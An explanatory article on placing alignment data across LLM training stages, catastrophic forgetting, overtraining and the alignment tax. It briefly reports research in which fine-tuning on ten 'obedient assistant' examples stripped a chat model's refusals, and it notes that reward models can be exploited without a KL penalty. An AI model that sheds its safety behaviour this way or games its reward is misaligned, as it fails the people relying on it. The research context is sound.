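# Combining pre-training with alignment training: order, data mixing and forgetting

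## What are the stages of training, and where can alignment data go?

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and developers train it in stages. The first stage, pre-training, uses a very large collection of general text to give the model a command of language and a store of facts. The result is called the base model. All later training is post-training, which uses much smaller sets of data to shape how the model behaves towards its users. Alignment is the part of the work that concerns the model's behaviour. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, their paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) count a model as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless.

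Alignment training usually comes last, which lets developers revise it without repeating the much longer pre-training stage. But this order also means using a small amount of data to change behavior the model learned from a vast amount, which can damage some of what it learned earlier. Researchers have therefore tried adding data about good conduct during pre-training or just after it, or mixing general text back in during alignment training. Comparing these approaches requires knowing what each stage does to the model.

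### Predicting the next token

During pre-training the model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For a text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model whose adjustable numbers, or parameters, are $\theta$, the training loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

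The training algorithm adjusts $\theta$ a little at a time to make this number smaller. A position adds nothing to the sum if the model gave the true next token a probability of 1, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. Training this way on enough text produces what *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) describes as linguistic fluency and broad world knowledge. The usual estimate is that training uses computing power most efficiently at about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the figure for recent production systems in the hundreds to thousands. Developers train small models for longer because they take less computing power to run afterwards than large ones.

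Nothing in the formula separates good text from bad. If the original page contained an insult, the model lowers its loss by predicting the insult. Ouyang and colleagues say the problem is that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A base model may answer a question with more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mix of training texts has already given the model tendencies and assumptions, so alignment never starts from a neutral model.

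Many developers now add a midtraining stage before post-training, which keeps the same loss as pre-training but changes the data. The stage has no settled definition. *OctoThinker* (2025), a paper on preparing models for reinforcement learning, says the word reportedly came from a mid-2024 OpenAI job description. According to *ReMiT* (2026), developers usually replace much of the general web text with a smaller, better mixture that is richer in code, science and reasoning. They also quickly lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, towards zero. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) counts a stage as midtraining only if the mixture also keeps some general pre-training text, and otherwise calls it continued pre-training.

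There is no sharp line between midtraining and post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose data and code are all public. Their midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning, to prepare the models for later training. Such a base model has already been trained on questions with good answers before alignment training begins.

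### Imitation, preference and checkable tasks

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still uses the next-token loss, but it trains on example conversations, and developers usually compute the loss only on the answer's tokens. The model learns to give high probability to answers like those in the examples. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and trained GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time, on about 13,000 prompts. Imitation is limited because a demonstration contains one good answer and no information about which other answers would have been nearly as good and which terrible.

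Preference training supplies that information. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a separate reward model to their choices. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then for each pair with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ the reward model minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

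where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference of scores into a probability that a person would prefer $y_w$. Ouyang and colleagues had each labeller rank between four and nine answers, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The labels are noisy: their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The language model then writes answers of its own, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes it so as to raise

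$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

on average. Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities lie from another's, and $\beta$ sets how much the drift costs. Without the penalty, the model could find odd answers that score well with the reward model and that no person would want.

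Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model. The model does not have to generate new answers during training, so the method is simpler and takes less compute.

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program judges the model's work instead of a person. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and its reward depends on whether the program finds the result correct. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then this kind of reinforcement learning, which Ettinger and colleagues extended from mathematics to code and general chat. This stage mostly trains capability. It matters to alignment largely because it comes after the stages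 that teach conduct and could weaken what they taught.

### Kinds of alignment data

The same work often produces both demonstrations and comparisons. Sencar and colleagues spent about a year with seven experts in Islamic ethics, theology and law, who put questions to three language models side by side and kept the questions that at least one model answered unacceptably. The experts then wrote a good answer to each, or edited a model's answer until it was good, which produced about 2,800 demonstrations. The team also paired the unacceptable answers with the curated ones, giving a preference set of nearly 5,400 pairs. Expert data of this quality is slow to make, and the amounts are tiny compared with a pre-training corpus.

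Developers can also label existing web text. A classifier or a set of rules scores each passage, and the developer puts a marker of the score in front of it. The model still learns from the bad passages, but it learns to associate them with the marker for bad text. When the model is used, the developer can supply the marker for good text. Ouyang and colleagues list such control markers among earlier methods. Developers can also use the scores to drop passages or change how often they appear, although Sencar and colleagues note how hard this is with trillions of tokens.

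Synthetic documents are texts about conduct, written by a language model for use as training data. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts acceptably. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic used documents about Claude's constitution (the company's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about AIs that behave admirably, alongside chat demonstrations and reinforcement learning.

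The loss used in a training stage determines what data the stage can take. Any stage that predicts tokens can take documents, labelled text or demonstrations, since all of them are text. It can't use comparisons directly, because the next-token loss raises the probability of whatever text it receives and has no term that lowers the probability of a rejected answer. To use comparisons in pre-training, a developer must first turn them into labelled text or keep only the better answer of each pair. Reinforcement learning needs only prompts and a source of reward, not written answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts without human labels for their reinforcement learning stage.

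Content can also be converted from one format to another. Kutasov and colleagues turned their documents into conversations by having Claude write a user question that each document, lightly rephrased, would answer. The same lesson can therefore be taught as a document before chat training or as a conversation during it, and researchers need to report which they used for a fair comparison of placements.

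### Five placements

The earliest option is to spread alignment data throughout pre-training. Tice and colleagues did this in one set of models, with synthetic documents making up about 1% of the tokens. Each of their runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so mistakes are expensive. Only developers who pre-train their own models can use this option.

A developer can also start adding alignment data partway through pre-training, choosing both when to start and what share of the mixture the new data takes up. Liu and colleagues varied both, using code rather than alignment data. In one of their set-ups, code made up 20% of the mixture from about a tenth of the way into a run of 128 billion tokens.

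Developers can wait to add alignment data until midtraining, when the data mixture is changing anyway. They can then reuse a single pre-trained model for many attempts at alignment training.

Conventionally, all alignment data is used after pre-training, in supervised fine-tuning and preference training. People who work from a published base model often have no other option, because they may not have its pre-training data and cannot change what it was pre-trained on.

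Finally, alignment training can come after pre-training, with some pre-training data mixed back in, which is called replay. Ouyang and colleagues added updates on pre-training text to their reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues tried replay at the border between base-model training and post-training. After midtraining, they trained on another billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half replayed from the midtraining mixture, before moving on to conversations.

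Developers can use more than one of these placements. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it wrote that it uses the document at various stages of training. The experiments mostly compare models that all receive ordinary post-training but differ in the training before it.

### The sizes of the stages

The pipeline of Tice and colleagues is open and its budgets are easy to set side by side. Their models have 6.9 billion parameters.

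| Stage | Data | Share of counted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 500 billion tokens | 90.3% |
| Midtraining | 50 billion tokens | 9.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 4 billion tokens | 0.7% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 270,000 pairs | not counted in tokens |

The share of supervised fine-tuning is

$$\frac{4}{500 + 50 + 4} \approx 0.0072,$$

or about 0.7%, and even that counts every conversation twice, because the model went through the set two times. The preference pairs hardly alter the picture. If each pair held 2,000 tokens, which is a guess on the generous side, all of them together would come to about half a billion, or 0.1% of the total.

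Only about 150,000 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning conversations, or 7%, concern safety. If these are of average length, the model was trained on about 0.3 billion tokens of safety demonstrations out of 554 billion tokens in total, or roughly one in two thousand. Placing synthetic documents throughout training used 5.5 billion tokens, more than all of supervised fine-tuning, while placing them only in midtraining used 0.5 billion. Changing the placement can therefore easily change the quantity too, and an experiment that varies both at once cannot fully separate their effects.

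The term "midtraining" can cover quite different shares of training. Olmo 3's midtraining stage was less than 2% of the size of its pre-training, which used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, compared with a tenth for Tice and colleagues. Token counts are also a poor measure of effort. For the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, with 32 billion parameters, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for all base-model training and about 9 for post-training. Post-training took that long partly because they ran each stage several times to find good settings. Tice and colleagues had no reinforcement learning stage, in which developers of the strongest models now invest heavily, so the figure of 0.7% for their pipeline should not be taken as typical of the industry.

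Whatever the proportions, a placement of alignment data should be judged by how well the finished model behaves and how much it still knows. Researchers measure behavior with ratings by people, or with scenarios in which the model must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one. To check what the model still knows, they use standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, or recompute the next-token loss on held-out pre-training text. Catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data sharply reduces what the model learned earlier, appears as a rise in this loss. Good behavior does not guarantee that the model has kept its knowledge, or the reverse. An unaligned base model has lost nothing to alignment but may behave badly, and alignment can improve a model's behavior while making it worse at mathematics.

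## Why does alignment training erode what a model learned before?

Recent work such as *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery of catastrophic forgetting to McCloskey and Cohen, who described it in 1989 in connectionist networks, the small neural networks of the time. Those networks learned one task and then another, as language models do when they go through alignment training. Pre-training is the first task, and training on conversations or preference pairs is the second, which usually includes none of the pre-training text.

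### How a step on new data raises the old loss

Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the next-token loss on pre-training text and $L_{\text{new}}$ the loss on the alignment data. In the simplest form of training, each step of alignment changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\nabla L_{\text{new}}$ is the gradient, the direction in which the new loss rises fastest. The old loss appears nowhere in this formula. A step that lowers the new loss a little and raises the old loss a lot looks, to the training algorithm, exactly like a step that leaves the old loss alone.

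Suppose that after many such steps the parameters have moved by a total of $\Delta$ from the base model's parameters $\theta_0$. A Taylor expansion gives the approximate change in the old loss:

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0+\Delta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) \approx \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0)^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the old loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If pre-training has reached a minimum, the slope there is zero and the first term vanishes, as *Sculpting Subspaces* (2025) sets out in its derivation. The remaining term splits into a sum over the eigenvectors of $H$, which are perpendicular directions that each have a curvature of their own:

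$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H \Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2.$$

Here $c_i$ is the distance the parameters moved along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the old loss in that direction. A short move along a steep direction can raise the old loss much more than a long move along a flat one, which barely changes it. Because the distance is squared, the old loss rises slowly at first and then faster as the parameters move further.

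Mirzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, define forgetting as this rise in the first task's loss and bound it by $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same bound to the fine-tuning of language models. The Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is too large to write out, so the paper estimates its largest eigenvalue on 50 random training examples by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian, which needs only gradient computations. The bound describes the worst case, in which all the movement is along the direction of largest curvature. If the movement is spread evenly over all directions, the average curvature is a better guide than the maximum.

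Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the approximation can be arbitrarily bad when the parameters move far. Pre-training on web text also rarely runs until the loss stops falling, so the first term is small rather than zero. Alignment data that resembles useful pre-training text could therefore lower the old loss for a while. Curvature is only part of the explanation, because $\Delta$ depends on the new task. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) points out that forgetting from the same starting minimum varies greatly with the choice of second task, and proposes the new task's first gradient as a further predictor.

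### A two-parameter example

Take a model with only two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and let the old and new losses be

$$L_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(10x^2 + 0.1y^2\right), \qquad L_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left((x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2\right).$$

Pre-training has brought the model to the origin, where the old loss is zero. The old loss curves a hundred times more steeply in $x$ than in $y$, while the new loss curves equally in both. At the origin, the gradient of the new loss is $(-1,-1)$, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the model to $(0.1, 0.1)$. Later steps continue along the same diagonal until the model reaches $(1,1)$, the minimum of the new loss.

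| Position | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 1.26 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.01 | 4.09 |
| (1, 1) | 0.00 | 5.05 |

Of the final old loss of 5.05, $x$ contributes 5 and $y$ contributes 0.05, although the two parameters moved equally far. Most of the damage also comes late. The first half of the path brings three quarters of the improvement on the new task and a quarter of the harm to the old one. The last tenth lowers the new loss by 0.01 and raises the old loss by almost 1. A developer who watched only the new loss would see steady progress throughout.

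The new loss in this example has a single minimum, so training ends at the same point at any learning rate low enough for training to converge. But language models have far more parameters than a fine-tuning set can determine, so many different parameter values fit the conversations equally well, and they can differ in how much pre-training ability they preserve.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each at a range of learning rates. The training data was Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. At equal training loss, the models trained with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from the base model's.

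They attribute the forgetting to the length of each step. As a step gets longer, the new loss falls by less and less, because the loss curves upwards, while the representations keep drifting roughly in proportion to the step's length. One long step therefore causes more drift than several short ones that achieve the same improvement. Limited capacity, which forces a model of fixed size to give up old knowledge to make room for new, is hard to blame alone, because the runs at different learning rates had the same number of parameters and fitted the new data equally well, yet some forgot much more.

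Studies disagree on whether larger models forget less, so size alone is a poor basis for predicting how much a model will forget in a given alignment run. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared released models with the checkpoints they came from and found that larger models forget less after instruction tuning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, cite an earlier experiment by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting increased with model size from 1 to 7 billion parameters. Thede and colleagues gave seven models of up to 80 billion parameters the same further training and found that forgetting did not depend consistently on size. The experiments differ in their training recipes, and Harmon and colleagues find much less forgetting in the pipelines developers use than research on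 sequential training had suggested.

### Is the knowledge erased or only hidden?

A higher loss on old material means that the model's outputs have got worse, but the knowledge behind them may still be in the parameters. In the example, moving $x$ alone back to zero would undo almost all of the harm, cutting the old loss from 5.05 to 0.05, though the new loss would go back up to 0.5.

In 2023 Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that much forgetting in language models is of this kind. A model has to infer its task from the prompt. As Harmon and colleagues summarise the proposal, fine-tuning skews that inference but leaves the model's capabilities in place, so a different prompt can bring back a capability that seemed lost. Harmon and colleagues report behaviour consistent with this. When asked who was president, some models with extra training on code gave a response followed by program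 code, which made the real answer hard to extract. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

A stricter test uses facts that the model could have learned in only one place. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday and an employer. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them, then on questions and answers about the same people, which taught it the question format but no new facts. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never seen. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

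To test whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model at many points in this process, retrained each for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining half contained none of the tested facts, so a model that had really lost them would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and those from the end of the new task still scored 96%. The model had mostly lost the habit of applying its knowledge in the old task's format, which Zheng and colleagues call "task alignment". The term doesn't refer to good conduct, though they suspect the same thing happens to safety training.

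Their evidence on safety comes from Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused every harmful request in their test. After ten passes over ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none. Ten passes over ten examples of refusal then restored its refusal rate to about 99%. This is weaker evidence than the biography experiment, because ten refusals might be enough to teach refusal to a model that had never learned it, whereas a model can't learn one person's birthday by retraining on other people's.

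#### Why hidden facts can come back

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer a mechanism for hidden knowledge. They also used invented people, but took their cities, employers and other details from two sets of possible answers, the first for group A and the second for group B. After the model had learned both groups, they trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second set. Recall of group A collapsed, then partly recovered although nobody from group A reappeared in training, and then slowly declined again.

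They reproduce this in a small mathematical model in which each fact has a key, standing for the question, and a value, standing for the answer. Keys for similar questions overlap. Write the key of fact $i$ as

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is particular to one, and $\alpha$ sets how much they share. A gradient step on a new fact moves the internal representation of an old fact in proportion to the overlap of their keys, which is roughly $\alpha$. If $h_a$ is the old fact's representation and $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient over the new facts, then to a first approximation

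$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar\delta.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all of them shift together. Because the new answers all lie in one region, the shift favours that region and weakens the old facts whose answers lie elsewhere. Those facts remain recoverable because their positions relative to one another barely change.

The recovery comes from normalisation, an operation in every modern language model that rescales each internal representation to a fixed size. Because that size is fixed, the part that identifies an individual fact shrinks as the shared shift grows. Early on this helps with the new facts, because the model's individual guesses about them are wrong. Once the model has learned them, the shift obscures correct answers, so further training on the new facts reverses the shift and the model recovers the old facts. Training also makes small changes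 specific to each old fact, which accumulate and cause the slow final decline.

If this account is right, removing the shared shift should bring the old facts back. In a transformer trained on the invented people, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the output scores, and the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a real language model with about a billion parameters, on new facts and removed the single largest direction from the change to each weight matrix. Most of the old facts returned, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

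#### What hidden knowledge does not explain

These results show that a drop in performance doesn't necessarily mean new data has overwritten old knowledge. Some forgetting is real, however. The slow decline in the experiments of Palit and colleagues is actual erosion, and it grows with further training. The missing 4% in the biography experiment may be the same kind of loss.

Recovery is not guaranteed either. When Palit and colleagues taught OLMo 2 about invented people with random attributes, the old facts came back as training continued, but they never did when the new facts were the manufacturers of real products. A product's type helps predict its maker, so the shared shift kept helping with the new facts and training did not reverse it. Alignment data is probably more like the second case, since developers want the model to learn patterns that apply to many conversations. This is an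 extrapolation, because the experiments tested facts rather than conduct and used only one pre-trained model.

Recovering the knowledge can also take a lot of old data. Zheng and colleagues' recovery training used half of the old task, which covered five times as many people as the new one. Even when they kept 20% of the old questions in the mix during the new task, a form of replay, accuracy on the old task reached only 77%. Palit and colleagues chose to study facts because stored knowledge is easy to separate from access to it when the knowledge is factual. It is less clear how to test whether broader abilities, such as reasoning or writing style, survive. Even if a researcher could recover what was lost, a user who gets a worse answer to an ordinary question is still worse off.

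### Can a model have too much pre-training?

Longer pre-training can make a model more prone to forgetting during alignment, even though the model starts alignment knowing more. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report cases of this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took checkpoints (copies saved at different points in pre-training) of three public models, OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and LLM360-Amber-7B. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on instruction data or on conversations about images, choosing the learning rate that worked best for the new task. They then measured performance on that task and on ten standard tests of reasoning and knowledge.

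The base models kept improving with more pre-training, but the fine-tuned ones did not always. After instruction tuning on Anthropic-HH, OLMo-1B with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of instruction following, than the same model with 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a checkpoint with half as much pre-training. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining. The losses on the two tests were small, but it is surprising that 700 billion extra tokens made the fine-tuned model worse.

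The effect did not appear in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per parameter. In OLMo-1B, it appeared beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter. If this ratio is what matters, a 7-billion-parameter model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to show the effect. Nobody has established that it is, and the main evidence from public models comes from one small model, OLMo-1B.

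#### Growing sensitivity

Springer and colleagues attribute the effect to growing sensitivity, meaning that the same change to the parameters does more harm after longer pre-training. They could not isolate this with the OLMo checkpoints, which came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later checkpoints had been trained on more tokens but also had a lower learning rate. They therefore pre-trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run.

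First they added random noise to the pre-trained model's parameters. For noise of a fixed size, the harm to the model's predictions of web text increased steadily with more pre-training. Random noise moves the parameters in all directions, so in the approximation above this harm reflects the average curvature of the old loss. At first the base model improved faster than the harm grew, so the noisy model improved too. Later the harm grew faster than the base model improved, and more pre-training made the noisy model worse.

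Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. The team then picked the best rate for each new task, as a developer would. Long pre-training still made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting web text for four of the six fine-tuning datasets, and eventually worse at the new task for two. A lower learning rate could delay the harm, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

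Their theory concerns a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Let the $n$-th feature have strength $\sigma_n$, let $d$ be the dimension of the network and let $\gamma$ be the size of the noise. Learning this feature reduces the loss by $\sigma_n^2$, but it also gives the noise another way to do harm, which costs at least $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. The loss after adding noise therefore changes by at least

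$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

This is positive once $\sigma_n$ falls below $2d\gamma^2$. From then on, each new feature is too weak to make up for the fragility it adds. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning when the new task differs enough from the old one. Penalizing movement away from the starting parameters delays the turning point, but the model then fits the new task less closely.

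#### The learning rate as a rival explanation

Rofin and colleagues confirmed that later checkpoints forget more under fine-tuning at high learning rates, but they attribute this instead to the decay of the learning rate during pre-training. The two-parameter example shows why this could matter. A step of gradient descent on the old loss multiplies $x$ by $1 - 10\eta$. If $\eta$ exceeds 0.2, that factor is below $-1$, so $x$ jumps back and forth across the minimum and moves farther from it each time. In general, gradient descent cannot settle where the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. A high learning rate therefore keeps the model out of sharply curved regions, and lowering the rate lets the model enter them.

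Full-sized language models use more complicated optimisers, and Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that the rule carries over. They therefore took checkpoints of five public models from different points in pre-training, added noise to the parameters, and measured how much the predictions changed. The developers of two of these models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, held the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it only at the end. Sensitivity to the noise stayed flat while the rate was constant, even though the models were seeing more tokens, and rose sharply when the rate began to fall. When the team fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM3, forgetting jumped at the same point.

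This is good evidence that the token count alone is not responsible. It is weaker evidence about the learning rate, and Rofin and colleagues call it correlational. Midtraining usually changes the data mixture along with the learning rate, so their effects could be hard to separate. The small models of Springer and colleagues also complicate the learning-rate explanation. They all finished with a learning rate of zero, yet the ones with more pre-training were still more sensitive. Perhaps a longer run spends more steps at low rates, or perhaps the amount of training has its own effect.

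Experiments that change how the base model is trained test the cause more directly. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts et al., 2026) reduced later forgetting by controlling this curvature during pre-training, according to Rofin and colleagues. Other options include a higher learning rate in pre-training or a shorter learning-rate decay. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* drops the decay altogether. For developers who start from somebody else's base model, Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest fine-tuning learning rate that still teaches the new task well.

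Where to put alignment data depends partly on which explanation is right. If the decay is mainly responsible, the conventional order begins alignment training just when the base model is most fragile, and developers could avoid some of the harm by starting earlier. But a checkpoint from before the decay also has less ability to lose. Rofin and colleagues measured how far each checkpoint's performance fell during fine-tuning, and a checkpoint whose performance fell less may still end up worse because it started lower.

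## How much do models lose when they are aligned?

Researchers call the capability that a model loses through alignment the alignment tax. To measure it, they test the model on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers, before and after alignment, and compare the average scores. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, define the loss as

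$$F = C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta), \qquad C(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k(\pi),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before alignment, $\pi_\theta$ is the model after it, and $c_k$ is the score on the $k$-th of $K$ benchmarks. A positive $F$ means that the model got worse.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 76.9 out of 100 on five tests of general knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. After DPO on the harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic-HH, it averaged 71.4, a drop of 5.4 points. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost only 1.5 points after the same training. Both companies had already post-trained their models, so these figures leave out any losses from that earlier training.

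### The choice of starting point

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues published scores for GPT-3, for the version after supervised fine-tuning and for the version after reinforcement learning, so a reader can work out the tax from either starting point. These are the scores of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
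|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 |
| RTE (whether a passage implies a statement) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 |

On HellaSwag, the final model scored 3.2 points below GPT-3 but 1.8 points above the fine-tuned model. On DROP, supervised fine-tuning did not lower the score, and the whole loss came from reinforcement learning. The full loss from post-training should be measured against the base model, and the loss from reinforcement learning alone against the fine-tuned model. A paper may report a small loss only because it used a fine-tuned model as the baseline.

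A base model often needs worked examples in the prompt to answer questions in the expected form, while an aligned model usually does not. If researchers compare the two without examples, the aligned model may score higher only because it answers in that form.

### Early measurements disagreed

The InstructGPT results provide no evidence that larger models avoid the alignment tax. On SQuADv2, the models with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters lost 10.8 and 10.0 points after the full alignment process, and the largest model lost 17.8. Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing pre-training text into the reinforcement learning. They thought a low tax was important because a high one would give people a reason to use unaligned models.

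Anthropic's researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion at about the same time. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that modest alignment interventions did not harm the performance of large models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) then tested RLHF models of up to 52 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. RLHF made the small models worse. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples, and did about as well as before when it contained some. These large models fell behind their base models only on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. RLHF also made models that Anthropic had first fine-tuned on code better at programming, presumably because they followed instructions better.

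The choice of tests may explain part of the disagreement. Of the seven benchmarks, Ouyang and colleagues used only HellaSwag. Most of the others are multiple-choice, though TriviaQA requires a written answer. InstructGPT lost most on tests where it had to write the answer, such as DROP and SQuADv2. These score an answer by how many words it shares with a short reference answer, such as "25 to 44", so a model trained to reply in full, polite sentences would lose points even when it is right. Neither team tested this explanation, and their training recipes also differed.

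In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023), Luo and colleagues trained BLOOMZ models of 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters on one task after another. According to Harmon and colleagues' summary, forgetting grew with model size and reached about 10% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Luo and colleagues also compared Meta's LLaMA-7B with Alpaca, a version of it fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction examples. The main experiment is better evidence about learning narrow tasks in sequence than about alignment, because BLOOMZ was already instruction-tuned and developers do not usually align a model one small task at a time.

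### Counting question by question

All these studies compared averages, and an average can stay the same while the model's knowledge changes a good deal. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after alignment, the alignment tax is zero. But the model may have lost 80 of its old correct answers and gained 80 new ones, and the new ones don't help someone who relied on one of the lost answers.

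Harmon and colleagues therefore compare the model's answers to each question before and after training. Forgetting is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Backward transfer here means the share that went from incorrect to correct. In the example, both are 8%. Subtracting forgetting from backward transfer gives the change in average accuracy, which is the old measure, but that change alone isn't enough to work out the two shares.

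Multiple-choice tests need a correction for luck. Assume that the model either knows an answer or picks one of $k$ options at random. If its accuracy is $a$, then the share of questions that it gets right by guessing is

$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}.$$

With four options and an accuracy of 70%, this is $0.3/3 = 0.1$. The model knows 600 answers and guesses at the other 400, getting 100 of them right. Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting due to chance by multiplying the share of lucky answers before training by the share of wrong answers afterwards:

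$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}).$$

In the example this is $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$, or 30 questions. Subtracting them leaves 50 lost answers, and the same correction leaves 50 gained. The most the model could have lost is 600, the number of questions it answered correctly without guessing before alignment.

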